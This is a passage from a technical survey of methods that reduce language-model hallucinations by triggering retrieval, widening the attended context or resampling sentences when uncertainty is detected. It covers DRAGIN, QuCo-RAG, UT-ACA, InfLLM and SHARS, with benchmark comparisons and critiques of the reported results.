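### DRAGIN: weighing doubt by importance

FLARE did much worse with some other models. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts, Llama 2 13B answered 22.3% correctly without any search and 18.0% with FLARE. These figures come from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, who proposed a different trigger. Their system scores every token i as

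score(i) = Hᵢ · aᵢ · sᵢ

where Hᵢ is the entropy at that position and aᵢ is the highest attention that any later token pays to token i. The last factor, sᵢ, is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. A doubtful word therefore starts a search only if it carries meaning and the following text depends on it. Because aᵢ requires later tokens, DRAGIN can score a word only after the model has written past it.

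When a score exceeds the threshold, DRAGIN cuts the text at the flagged token and keeps the start of the sentence. It builds its query from the earlier words that received the most attention from the flagged token, in their original order. These words can come from anywhere in the preceding text but never include the flagged word itself. In the bridge example, the query might add the name of a river from two paragraphs earlier. A confident error among those earlier words could still mislead the search.

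With DRAGIN, Llama 2 13B answered 31.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Su and colleagues also tested the timing of searches separately from the query. To compare timing, they used the last complete sentence as every system's query on IIRC, a reading comprehension test. DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7%, compared with 12.8% for FLARE's and 17.1% for searching at every sentence. They then fixed the timing and varied the query on HotpotQA, where DRAGIN's query scored 31.4% and FLARE's scored 26.2%.

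So both parts can help, but not always. On IIRC, the complete DRAGIN system scored 18.5% with this model, slightly less than with the plain last-sentence query. A single search before writing scored 19.6%. DRAGIN also needs the model's attention values, which a closed model's API doesn't provide.

### Triggers that look beyond token probabilities

Later systems differ mainly in what triggers a search. ETC, the method in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025), uses the change in entropy from token to token instead of its level. It still relies on the model's own uncertainty, so like earlier systems it can miss errors the model makes confidently.

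*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) decides when to search by counting names in the model's training data instead of measuring the model's uncertainty. Before the model writes, the system searches for documents if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in that data. After each sentence, a small model extracts claims in the form of a subject, a relation and an object. If the subject and object never occur within the same 1,000-token stretch of the training data, the system searches for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence. The query leaves out the object because it is often the invented part.

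In one example from the QuCo-RAG paper, a model named the wrong director for a film. DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the false name and high uncertainty to "II", a token copied from the question. QuCo-RAG flagged the error because the film and the supposed director never appeared together in the pretraining corpus.

With the open model OLMo 2 13B, QuCo-RAG answered 41.7% of two-article questions correctly. ETC came second with 29.7%, while FLARE scored 26.2%, below the 28.5% that the model reached without searching. On HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG scored 35.0% with 1.84 model calls and 1.70 searches per question, compared with 29.7% for a single search at the start. With a smaller OLMo model and questions about names that appeared no more than ten times in the data, FLARE and DRAGIN barely improved on using no search, which suggests that the model's uncertainty gave little warning in these cases.

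The method requires a searchable index of about 4 trillion tokens. The index doesn't have to be the model's own training data, since the OLMo index raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on two-article questions from 51.0% with a single search to 59.7%. But false claims can pass, because two names can appear in the same passage without being related in the way claimed, and true claims can fail if the data uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for New York City. The rule also seems a poor fit for private documents such as unpublished contracts, where almost every pair of names would be new to the index, so correct sentences would trigger searches too.

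Reasoning models present another difficulty because a single answer can run to thousands of tokens. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, score each reasoning step, which averages about 127 tokens. The score combines the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether three alternative continuations agree. A small trained network uses the score to decide whether to search. The system then adds the evidence after the doubtful step and tells the model to continue. It doesn't roll back, so if the step was wrong, the error stays in the context.

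On MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts, their system reached an F1 of 71.2 with 1.8 searches and 14.1 seconds per question. FLARE reached 62.3 with 2.8 searches and 16.9 seconds. Both used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

A developer can also train the model to signal uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for writing an "uncertain" marker when its reasoning was shaky. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. Of these systems, this one targets confident errors most directly. Confident factual errors with no marker fell from 48.5% of wrong answers before training to 4.3% afterwards, though an automatic rule of thumb sorted the errors into types.

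*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes another model that learned to start its own searches. When allowed up to ten per question, it usually made two or fewer.

### Comparing triggers at equal cost

A system that searches more often gets more evidence and more attempts, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of its trigger. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same search engine. They counted model calls and searches per question but set no common limit on them. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. TriviaQA questions usually need one fact, while 2WikiMultihopQA questions need information from two articles.

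| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Model calls | Searches | 2WikiMultihopQA: correct | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 61.0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Search if the highest token entropy is too high | 65.0% | 1.2 | 0.22 | 37.6% | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| FLARE | 64.8% | 2.1 | 1.39 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.85 |
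| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 4.1 | 2.06 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.92 |
| Keep searching after each sentence until an answer appears | 60.8% | 2.7 | 2.74 | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.38 |

On trivia, the simple entropy rule matched FLARE with about a sixth as many searches. On the two-article questions, the methods that could search repeatedly did clearly better. DRAGIN's timing let it match the accuracy of the last method in the table with a third fewer searches, but it required more model calls.

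Guo, Gu and colleagues limited every method to one search per question. Each method first answered without documents, and could then search and answer again. The results below are averages over five sets of 500 questions.

| Method | Exact matches | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| FLARE | 20.8% | 99.0% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
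| Model trained to write the marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Model trained to state its confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

Since each search led to a second answer, FLARE wrote about 2.0 answers per question, DRAGIN 1.8 and the confidence-trained model 1.5. FLARE searched on nearly every question yet scored well below the "always search" rule, so its trigger can't explain most of that gap, but its queries or the way it rewrote answers may. Results from the two trained models don't isolate the effect of the trigger either, because the training itself made them better at answering.

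Guo, Wu and Yiu ran a cleaner test. They replaced their score with random triggering while keeping the average at 1.8 searches, and F1 on MuSiQue fell from 71.2 to 62.7. This is good evidence that timing matters, at least in this system. The random version still did about as well as FLARE while using one fewer search, which suggests that the rest of the system contributed too.

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared a confidence trigger with simple rules that ignore confidence, such as searching for a random half of the questions. They limited the average number of passages per question and evaluated short answers from two Qwen3 models. With a limit of half a passage, the trigger beat the simple rules in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of two passages, its largest gain was 5.1 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA.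 There it skipped the search for 61% of questions, averaging 0.39 searches and 1.39 model calls per question.

However, the model has to answer once without documents before the system can measure its confidence. In that setting, the first answer took 107 milliseconds, nearly as long as the 132 milliseconds needed to search and answer with one passage. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equal time, the trigger kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings.

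### When the new documents do harm

Searching can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dong and colleagues call the share of questions that passages fix the rescue rate, and the share that they spoil the harm rate. Even a perfect trigger can improve on the better of two fixed rules, always or never searching, by no more than

maximum gain = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

When the smaller Qwen3 model received five Wikipedia passages per TriviaQA question, the rescue rate was 14.7% and the harm rate was 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could gain 13.2 points over always searching. When the passages came from a small pool prepared for each question, the rescue rate was 33.7% and the harm rate was 3.7%. A perfect trigger could then gain only 3.7 points, so a system might as well always search.

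Retrieval can hurt stronger models more. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 68.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory but only 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages. For longer answers of eight to ten sentences, Min, Zhang and colleagues found that FLARE lowered overlap with the reference answers from 21.9 to 19.1, using 4.53 searches per question. QuCo-RAG raised it to 28.9 with 1.72 searches.

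A confidence trigger may not catch this damage either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard uncertainty measures can fail to rise when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu traced 31% of their system's failures to evidence that arrived while the model was still exploring possible approaches, and 18% to evidence that contradicted sound reasoning.

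An improvement after a search is also weak evidence that the documents helped. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model solved 83.2% of 1,319 school maths problems when it could search, compared with 82.1% when it couldn't. It searched on only 7% of the problems, and the results were seldom useful. The paper suggests that pausing to reflect helped more than the retrieved text did. The difference is about 15 problems, so it could also be due to chance.

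### Reading the prompt again

Plain rollback takes little compute because the system can crop the KV cache and continue. FLARE and DRAGIN put the new documents at the start of the prompt, which changes the keys and values of everything after them. A simple implementation then has to reprocess the user's request and all the accepted text.

If new documents go in front of the source, the model has to process the source again after each search. This hardly matters for a short question, but an answer of 80 sentences about a 100,000-token source, with a search at every second sentence, would require processing the source 40 more times, or 4 million tokens in all. FLARE and DRAGIN also replace the old documents at each search. This keeps the prompt from growing, but evidence for earlier sentences is no longer in the prompt when the model writes later ones.

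Guo, Wu and Yiu put the evidence after the existing reasoning, so the cache for the earlier text remains valid. The first token after a search arrives 2.1 times sooner than with full recomputation. Because the context grows with every search, they keep only the most relevant sentences from the evidence, which reduces the added text by 73%.

The search also takes time. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes DRAGIN for starting a search only after uncertainty has appeared. Guo, Wu and Yiu's system guesses the next query and fetches documents for it while the model is still reasoning. In 37% of cases, the guess matched the query that was later needed.

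### Outside documents and unread parts of the source

FLARE and QuCo-RAG search outside collections such as Wikipedia, which makes them suited to reducing factual hallucinations. If the task is to summarize a supplied document, outside evidence can introduce new errors, because a summary that corrects the document's mistakes is unfaithful to it.

For contextual hallucination, the evidence has to come from the supplied text, perhaps from a part the model was not attending to. A system can divide the text into passages and search those. *IntrAgent* (2026), which deals with questions about research papers, adapts DRAGIN in roughly this way by running it on a store of paragraphs labelled with their document titles. The search can still return the wrong paragraph, but it can't bring in claims from outside the collection. If no passage supports the draft, the model should say that the information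 is missing, whereas an outside search might supply a plausible answer.

Retrieved passages still add text for the model to process. When the whole document is already in the KV cache, a system can instead let the model use stored blocks it had left out, as UT-ACA does.

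## Widening the context for one uncertain token: UT-ACA

UT-ACA, short for Uncertainty-Triggered Adaptive Context Allocation, lets a model attend to only a small part of a long document as it writes each token. When a detector flags a token as doubtful, the system deletes that token, lets the model attend to more of the document, and has it write the token again.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model extracting someone's date of birth from a long text. When the model reaches the day of the month with a window of only one 16-token block, it ranks "9" first and the correct "29" third. Expanding the window to 64 blocks, or 1,024 tokens, moves "29" to first.

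The printed log-probabilities for "29" are harder to interpret. They are −5.13 before and −4.56 after, or about 0.6% and 1%. If the top-ranked token had a probability of only 1%, the model would have to be spreading its probability over at least 95 tokens, although a month has at most 31 days. The change in rank is probably more reliable than these values.

### Looking up blocks in the KV cache

UT-ACA takes its method of choosing what to attend to from an earlier system. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfLLM*, wanted models trained on a few thousand tokens to handle much longer texts without further training. InfLLM cuts the stored keys and values into blocks of consecutive tokens and picks a few representatives for each block. These are the tokens that score highest on

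rₘ = (1/L) Σⱼ qₘ₊ⱼ · kₘ

where kₘ is the key of token m, qₘ₊ⱼ is the query of the token j places later, and the sum runs over the next L tokens. A high score means that the text just after a token drew heavily on it. L is also the length of the local window, the stretch of recent text that InfLLM always keeps in view.

When the model writes a new token with query q, InfLLM scores every block B by its representatives:

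score(B) = Σ q · k, over the representative keys k of B

The model then attends to the highest-scoring blocks, along with the opening tokens of the prompt and the local window. Xiao and colleagues used blocks of 128 tokens with four representatives each, and a local window of 4K tokens.

Training on 8K-token sequences doesn't cover tokens 200,000 positions apart. InfLLM avoids distances outside the training range by treating everything beyond the local window as exactly L tokens away. It also keeps most blocks in main memory, so the GPU holds only the representatives and the blocks in current use. This let Xiao and colleagues process 100K tokens with 26 GB of GPU memory.

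The lookup does not always find the right block. On ∞-Bench, a set of tests whose texts average about 145,000 tokens, InfLLM raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 18.4 to 45.0. Nearly all of the gain came from two tests of finding a number planted in the text. On a third test, in which the model must find one value in a long list of key-value pairs, the score fell from 6.2 without InfLLM to 5.0 with it. Summaries did not improve either.

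In its main tests, UT-ACA uses blocks of 16 tokens. The texts in those tests average 252,000 tokens, or about 15,750 blocks. The widest window holds 96 blocks, which is 0.6% of a text of that length. If the lookup ranks the passage with the answer 97th, the window will not include it even after a rollback.

Widening also requires that the blocks still exist. Some systems save memory by deleting cache entries, which no later step can recover (Behnam, Sobhani et al., 2026, *RoCoKV*).

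### One token back, then the widest window

For each token UT-ACA goes through these steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the KV cache.
2. The model writes a tentative token while attending to the current number of blocks.
3. The detector reads the model's activations for that token and decides whether the token is safe.
4. If the token is safe, UT-ACA keeps it and shrinks the window for the next one.
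5. If it is not, UT-ACA restores the snapshot, widens the window to its maximum, and has the model write the token again.

UT-ACA widens the window straight to its maximum size and keeps the regenerated token without another check. If the window was already at its maximum when the detector flagged the first token, UT-ACA accepts that token because it can't widen the window further.

The window shrinks more gradually than it grows. In the main test with Llama 3.1 8B, it loses 16 blocks after each token that passes the check, so a window of 96 blocks needs six such tokens to return to a single block. The tokens after a flagged one therefore also get a wider window, which helps because a date or a name usually takes several tokens.

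UT-ACA does not ban the deleted token. If the wider evidence supports the same word, the model can simply write it again.

But going back only one token is a serious restriction. Suppose the source is a biography of someone who studied at Harvard, and the model has already written "Stan" when the detector flags the next token. The wider window may now include "Harvard", but the model still has to continue from "Stan", and the most likely continuation may still be "ford". CoBa would have gone back further. UT-ACA has to catch an error at its first token, or the error stays in the text and can lead to more errors.

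### How the detector decides

The detector has two inputs: the logit margin m and an embedding e from the model's last layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). The embedding carries information about what the token means, which helps with near-synonyms, where the margin alone can be misleading.

One encoder turns the embedding into 64 numbers, and a second turns the margin into another 64. The detector adds the two lists and rescales the result:

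zₜ = LN(W · eₜ + b + MLP(mₜ))

W and b are learned weights, MLP is a small network that expands the margin from one number to 64, and LN is the rescaling step. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one token to the next, then combines zₜ with what it has kept from earlier tokens:

hₜ, cₜ = LSTM(zₜ, hₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁)

Here c is the memory and h is the output. With the memory, several slightly doubtful tokens in a row can count for more than one would alone. A few more layers turn hₜ into probabilities for "correct", "unknown" and "hallucination" that add up to one. Zhou and colleagues call this the generation difficulty metric.

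Versions of the paper state the trigger in two ways. In the current one, UT-ACA goes back when "unknown" or "hallucination" is the most probable of the three classes:

max(p_unk, p_hal) > p_cor

The other version adds the two together:

p_unk + p_hal > p_cor

The second rule flags more tokens. With probabilities of 0.45 for "correct", 0.30 for "unknown" and 0.25 for "hallucination", only the second rule would cause a rollback.

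For training, Zhou and colleagues generated 10,000 short synthetic biographies. Each contained one invented fact, such as an email address, among filler sentences like "The sky is really blue". They made the model's window shorter than the statement of the fact, so the model often had to guess or say it did not know. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each token the model wrote, and people then checked the labels.

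The validation set had 120 texts with six kinds of fact that did not occur in training. On this set, the detector classified 83.43% of tokens correctly. It caught 89.71% of the uncertain tokens, those labelled "unknown" or "hallucination", and passed 81.27% of the certain ones. A simple threshold on the logit margin classified 62.52% of tokens correctly and caught fewer than half of the uncertain ones. The detector's figures are probably slightly too high, because Zhou and colleagues trained it eight times and picked the best result on this validation set.

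### Why "unknown" is a class of its own

A model with a narrow window may reply that a date of birth is not mentioned when the document does contain it. The model has not fabricated a date, but its reply is wrong because it saw too little of the document. In Roig's tests, by contrast, the same reply was the right answer to every probe.

Confidence scores tend to miss this kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that with very small windows the model became overconfident in its "unknown" replies, whose logits often looked more like those of correct answers than those of hallucinated ones. If the training labels put "unknown" and "hallucination" in one class, the detector has to learn to assign both high-confidence and low-confidence patterns to that class.

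To test this, the researchers merged the two classes and retrained the detector. Its accuracy fell only from 83.43% to 82.74%, but the final score on the long biographies fell from 70.48% to 67.99%, with almost the same number of attended tokens. This supports the three-way design, though a drop of 2.49 points on 100 biographies could be due to chance.

The design also works reasonably well when a fact really is missing. UT-ACA will widen the window, the model will probably write "unknown" again, and the system will accept it. This takes some extra time.

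### False alarms are frequent but cheap

The detector passes 81.27% of certain tokens and wrongly flags the other 18.73%. How much this matters depends on how many tokens are uncertain. If 10% are uncertain, then out of 1,000 tokens the detector flags about 90 of the 100 uncertain ones and 169 of the 900 certain ones. It therefore flags about 26% of all tokens, and only about a third of those flags are correct.

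| Share of tokens that are uncertain | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% | 35% |
| 28% | 39% | 65% |

The last row is close to the validation set, where the published accuracy and recall imply that between 26% and 29% of tokens were uncertain. Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave the model too little context there. In ordinary text, fewer tokens are probably uncertain, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. There will also be fewer rollbacks than flags, because UT-ACA accepts flagged tokens when the window is already fully open.

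In CoBa or REVERSE, a false alarm deletes sound text and may force a worse wording. In UT-ACA it mostly wastes computation, since the model can write the same token again with more evidence in view. Zhou and colleagues illustrated the difference by replaying four answers and changing one detector decision in each:

| Change | Score | Average attended tokens | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress a false alarm, case 1 | 100% → 100% | 379 → 368 | 12 → 10 |
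| Suppress a false alarm, case 2 | 100% → 100% | 370 → 360 | 9 → 9 |
| Add a missed flag, case 1 | 16.7% → 66.7% | 173 → 238 | 1 → 6 |
| Add a missed flag, case 2 | 8.3% → 75.0% | 317 → 385 | 1 → 9 |

In each of the last two answers, a single missed flag had caused the loss of at least half the facts. Correcting it led to several more rollbacks later in both answers, so the improvement came from more than one rewritten token. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and caution that they are not estimates of the average effect. Still, the cases suggest that a system that undoes only one token should set its threshold low and tolerate the false alarms.

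### Results on very long biographies

The main test used 100 biographies of 171K to 400K tokens, longer than either of the two models tested can normally read. GPT-OSS-120B wrote each one around six invented facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. Zhou and colleagues then padded the biographies with Wikipedia articles on subjects like volcanoes and the Roman Empire. The model being tested had to report all six facts, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers against the originals.

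These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. InfLLM used a fixed number of blocks for every token, so its maximum and average are the same.

| System | Maximum blocks | Average attended tokens | Seconds per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfLLM | 8 | 128 | 0.064 | 25.81% |
| InfLLM | 16 | 256 | 0.072 | 51.23% |
| InfLLM | 32 | 512 | 0.080 | 72.26% |
| UT-ACA | 32 | 123 | 0.069 | 45.23% |
| UT-ACA | 48 | 218 | 0.075 | 62.17% |
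| UT-ACA | 64 | 344 | 0.082 | 70.48% |
| UT-ACA | 96 | 498 | 0.097 | 74.61% |

UT-ACA scored higher than InfLLM whenever the two attended to roughly the same number of tokens. With about 125 tokens, it scored 45.23% against InfLLM's 25.81%. With about 500 tokens, the lead shrank to 2.35 points. UT-ACA also scored 70.48% with 344 tokens, a third fewer than InfLLM used to score 72.26%.

The comparison at equal maximum size is much less favorable to UT-ACA. When both systems could use up to 32 blocks, UT-ACA scored 45.23% and InfLLM 72.26%. UT-ACA averaged fewer than eight blocks, so it needed much less attention computation. But every token it rewrites gets the same 32 blocks that InfLLM uses for every token. If the detector caught each error at its first token, the two scores should be close. The 27-point gap suggests that the detector missed many errors or flagged them only after the model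 had committed to a wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues made up for this by raising the maximum to 96 blocks, but they did not run InfLLM with fixed windows of 48, 64 or 96. InfLLM's score rose by 21 points between 16 and 32 blocks, so a somewhat larger fixed window might well have matched UT-ACA's best result.

The lead of 2.35 points could also be due to chance. The individual scores that the paper lists for 30 of the biographies range from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the rest vary as much, an average over 100 biographies has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The difference between the two systems is somewhat more certain than this standard error suggests, because both answered the same questions.

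The automatic scoring seems sound enough. On the same 30 answers, human scores averaged 76.6% and GPT-OSS-120B's individual scores average 74.6%, although the paper reports the latter as 77.9%. Plain text matching gave only 27.9%, mainly because it penalizes differences in format, such as "June 3, 1888" for "1888-06-03".

With Qwen2 7B, which had its own detector, UT-ACA lost its large advantage at small windows, scoring 37.08% with 119 tokens while InfLLM scored 37.77% with 128. At large windows the result resembled Llama's, with UT-ACA scoring 56.64% at 432 tokens and InfLLM 54.72% at 512.

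The padding makes this search easier than many real ones. An article about volcanoes contains nothing that resembles a person's university, so there is little to confuse with the right block. A long contract or a family history would contain many similar names and dates.

### Fewer attended tokens, but no time saved

UT-ACA attends to relatively few tokens on average, but it was not always more accurate than InfLLM at similar speed. UT-ACA scored 70.48% at 0.082 seconds per token, while InfLLM scored 72.26% at 0.080 seconds. UT-ACA's best score took 0.097 seconds per token, about 21% longer than InfLLM's best. With smaller windows, UT-ACA kept a modest advantage at similar speed.

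Attention to the selected blocks is a small part of the work of producing a token. InfLLM took only 25% longer when its window grew from 128 to 512 tokens, because the model runs through all its layers either way. A rollback repeats that whole run. On these figures, a system that writes with 128 attended tokens and redoes one token in five with 512 is no faster than one that uses 512 throughout. The false-alarm calculation above gives a flag on about one token in four, so redoing every flagged token would be slower than using 512 throughout.

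For maximum windows of 32 to 128 blocks, Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary generation took 4.50 to 10.52 seconds per answer and regeneration after rollbacks added 0.83 to 1.47 seconds. The detector took only about a tenth of a second in all, so regeneration accounts for most of the added time. They acknowledge that latency does not fall in proportion to the number of attended tokens and name less frequent rollback as a goal for future work.

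Over a complete task, UT-ACA is only about 3% slower than InfLLM, taking 98.42 to 102.98 seconds compared with 95.80 to 99.56. Most of the total time probably goes into reading the biography before the model writes anything. UT-ACA would therefore add little time on a task like this, with a huge input and a short answer. In a long report based on the same source, writing would take up more of the total, and the delay from rollbacks would be more noticeable.

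A narrower window does not reduce the stored cache either, because the system has to keep every block in case it is needed for the next token. The memory savings come from InfLLM moving blocks off the graphics processor. In one comparison, Xiao and colleagues measured 26.3 GB with InfLLM and 76.6 GB with full attention. InfLLM would save this much with or without rollback.

Other work has also found that reducing attention computation doesn't save a proportional amount of time. *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that methods which choose tokens for each query spend significant time estimating which ones matter. Behnam and colleagues cite a measurement in which H2O, a method that deletes less important cache entries, generated text at 0.69 times the speed of the uncompressed model. They had to write custom GPU code to make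 their own system faster than full attention.

### A better detector, nearly the same answers

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the detector one at a time and measured both its accuracy and the final score on the long biographies, with a maximum of 64 blocks.

| Parts of the detector | Detector accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 26.82% | – |
| Margin and LSTM | 53.71% | – |
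| Embedding only | 78.95% | 69.58% |
| Embedding and LSTM | 80.06% | 68.58% |
| Embedding and margin | 80.19% | 69.42% |
| All three | 83.43% | 70.48% |

Most of the benefit comes from the embedding. Adding the margin and the LSTM improved detection by 4.5 points but the final score by only 0.9, well within the noise. Adding the LSTM alone made detection slightly better and the answers slightly worse. The researchers did not measure final scores for the two versions without the embedding, because those versions were too poor at detection.

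The margin-only network scored 26.82%, which is odd because a plain threshold on the same margin reached 62.52%. A trained network with the same input should not do so much worse. It may have failed to train, in which case the margin is more useful than the table suggests.

Better detection hardly helped, possibly because the extra correct flags fell on tokens where one rollback came too late, or where the window was already wide from an earlier flag. Accuracy also weights every token equally, although the two replayed misses show that a few tokens can decide most of an answer. A more useful measure for this kind of system might be how often the detector flags the first token of a wrong fact.

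### Other kinds of text

The detector learned from short, formulaic sentences about invented people, so it is important to test it on ordinary documents. On ∞-Bench's book tasks, UT-ACA roughly matched InfLLM with somewhat fewer tokens. For summaries, it scored 28.43 with an average of 3,508 attended tokens, compared with InfLLM's 28.58 with 4,096. For questions about books, it scored 21.32 with 3,712 tokens, compared with InfLLM's 22.09 with 4,096.

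These averages are between 86% and 91% of the maximum window. UT-ACA used only 24% on the biographies, with the same maximum of 32 blocks and the same rate of shrinking. The blocks were larger on ∞-Bench, at 128 tokens each. The detector must have flagged tokens very often on the books, which kept the window almost fully open. The tasks may have needed more context, or unfamiliar prose may have triggered the detector. Either way, UT-ACA behaved much like InfLLM with a fixed window, and it had little room to widen the window when a token was in doubt.

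The two systems again had similar scores on RULER, a set of artificial tests of long-context reading. The table shows scores on RULER's question-answering tasks, with the average number of attended tokens in parentheses.

| Maximum blocks | InfLLM, 16K texts | UT-ACA, 16K texts | InfLLM, 8K texts | UT-ACA, 8K texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.25 (64) | 10.09 (48) | 12.60 (64) | 12.60 (51) |
| 8 | 14.05 (128) | 14.65 (105) | 14.90 (128) | 14.40 (108) |
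| 16 | 18.75 (256) | 17.90 (203) | 24.30 (256) | 24.85 (199) |
| 32 | 21.70 (512) | 21.65 (385) | 26.75 (512) | 26.85 (352) |

UT-ACA lost half a point with 8 blocks on the shorter texts and 0.85 points with 16 blocks on the longer ones. A summary table in the current paper shows heavier losses at small budgets, but its rows appear to be misaligned. It places UT-ACA's score at 105 tokens beside InfLLM's score at 256, which turns a lead of 0.60 into a deficit of 4.10. Calibrating the detector for RULER made little difference. With the largest window, average token use on the longer texts fell from 385 to 364. On the shorter texts, it rose from 352 to 367, and the score rose from 26.85 to 26.90.

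UT-ACA made its largest reduction in attended tokens on LongBench, a collection of somewhat shorter tasks. On questions about documents from several fields, it scored 33.37 with 95 attended tokens, nearly matching InfLLM's 33.83 with 256. But when Zhou and colleagues raised the maximum from 16 to 32 blocks, the score fell on three of the four tasks, including from 19.18 to 17.74 on meeting summaries. Extra blocks can bring in irrelevant passages as well as evidence, so retrying with the widest window is not always safest.

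### Changing the window without a rollback

A system can also widen the window before it writes the doubtful token. Behnam and colleagues do this in RoCoKV, which they built for models that reason at length about maths. It calculates the entropy at each step, smooths it over recent steps, and uses the result to set the number of attended tokens for the next step:

kₜ = (1 − αₜ₋₁) · k_narrow + αₜ₋₁ · k_wide

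Here α ranges from 0, when the model has been confident, to 1, when it has been uncertain. The wide setting is only 1.3 times the base size, and the narrow setting is 0.9 times. The model generates each token only once.

Measurements on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model support the idea behind UT-ACA. The model chose its 128 attended tokens by a fast approximate method, and the researchers checked how often choosing them exactly would change its preferred next token. The preferred token changed 1.4% of the time in the most confident tenth of steps and 65% of the time in the least confident tenth. The approximate method was about equally inaccurate in both cases, so the difference came from how easily an error could change the model's choice.

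The direction of the adjustment also matters. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that the model received less context when it was uncertain, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 80.00% to 5.80%. However, switching off the adjustment altogether lowered it nearly as far, to 9.20%.

RoCoKV avoids a second pass, but it relies on the uncertainty of earlier tokens. That works when uncertainty builds up over a stretch of reasoning. In the birth date example, uncertainty rises suddenly at the day of the month, and the model may have been confident about the tokens before it. UT-ACA can react to the uncertain token because it generates that token first. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same long documents.

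Both also set one window size for the whole model at each step, which may be too crude. *MOIRA* (2026) measured how many cached tokens are needed to capture 95% of the model's attention. The number differed greatly between layers and between attention heads, but the total over all layers varied much less from step to step. Any fixed allowance meant reading 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as necessary. If that holds for long documents, a system could save more by varying the window between heads than between tokens. But attention is an imperfect measure of evidence, since a date that decides the answer may receive only a small share of the attention.

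Full attention can also replace a trained detector. In *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026), a model drafts several tokens while attending to a small part of the cache, then checks them all in one pass over the whole cache and keeps the ones that pass. This spreads the computation for checking over several tokens and needs no labelled examples of hallucination. But the method only speeds up full attention, so it doesn't catch errors that the model would make even with the whole document in view. It also requires a model that can read the whole document properly, and the biographies in Zhou and colleagues' main test were too long for that.

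## Rejecting and resampling whole sentences: SHARS

While UT-ACA judges each token before the model has finished the statement it belongs to, SHARS (Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling) waits for a whole sentence, tests its claims, and lets the model continue only from text that has passed. Li, Channing and colleagues introduced it in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (2026), an ICML paper. The method is meant to stop snowballing by keeping false sentences out of the text, where they could mislead the model later.

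SHARS needs no documents or search engine. It relies on the model's own knowledge, so it targets factual hallucination and can't supply a fact the model lacks. In principle, it can test sentences with any hallucination detector. Li, Channing and colleagues chose a version of semantic entropy.

### What happens to a drafted sentence

Papernotes' *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes the procedure:

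1. The model drafts a sentence.
2. The detector splits the sentence into separate claims and tests each one.
3. If every claim passes, SHARS keeps the sentence. If every claim fails, SHARS discards it.
4. If only some claims pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims.
5. The model continues from the accepted text.

Suppose the draft is "Harwick Bridge is a stone arch bridge that opened in 1874", and only the year fails the check. The model then writes "Harwick Bridge is a stone arch bridge", which omits the year instead of correcting it.

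When SHARS rejects a sentence, it has to keep the model from writing the same thing again. According to Papernotes, it leaves the rejected sentence in the context while the model writes the next one, then removes the rejected sentence. The model has already covered that point, so it usually moves on to something else. SHARS therefore mostly skips the failed passage, whereas CoBa and REVERSE look for a better version of it.

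Skipping suits open-ended requests such as "Tell me about Harwick Bridge", because there are many other facts to mention. It is much less useful if the user asked when the bridge opened. Showing the model a false sentence, even briefly, also carries some risk. After "The bridge opened in 1874", the next sentence might begin "Two years later", which relies on the false date, and the detector would have to catch that error too.

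### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. The detector samples several answers to a question, groups the ones that mean the same, and computes entropy over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives a simple version:

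H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = (answers in group k) / (all answers)

To test the claim that Harwick Bridge opened in 1874, the detector could ask "In what year did Harwick Bridge open?" ten times. Suppose the answers fall into three groups:

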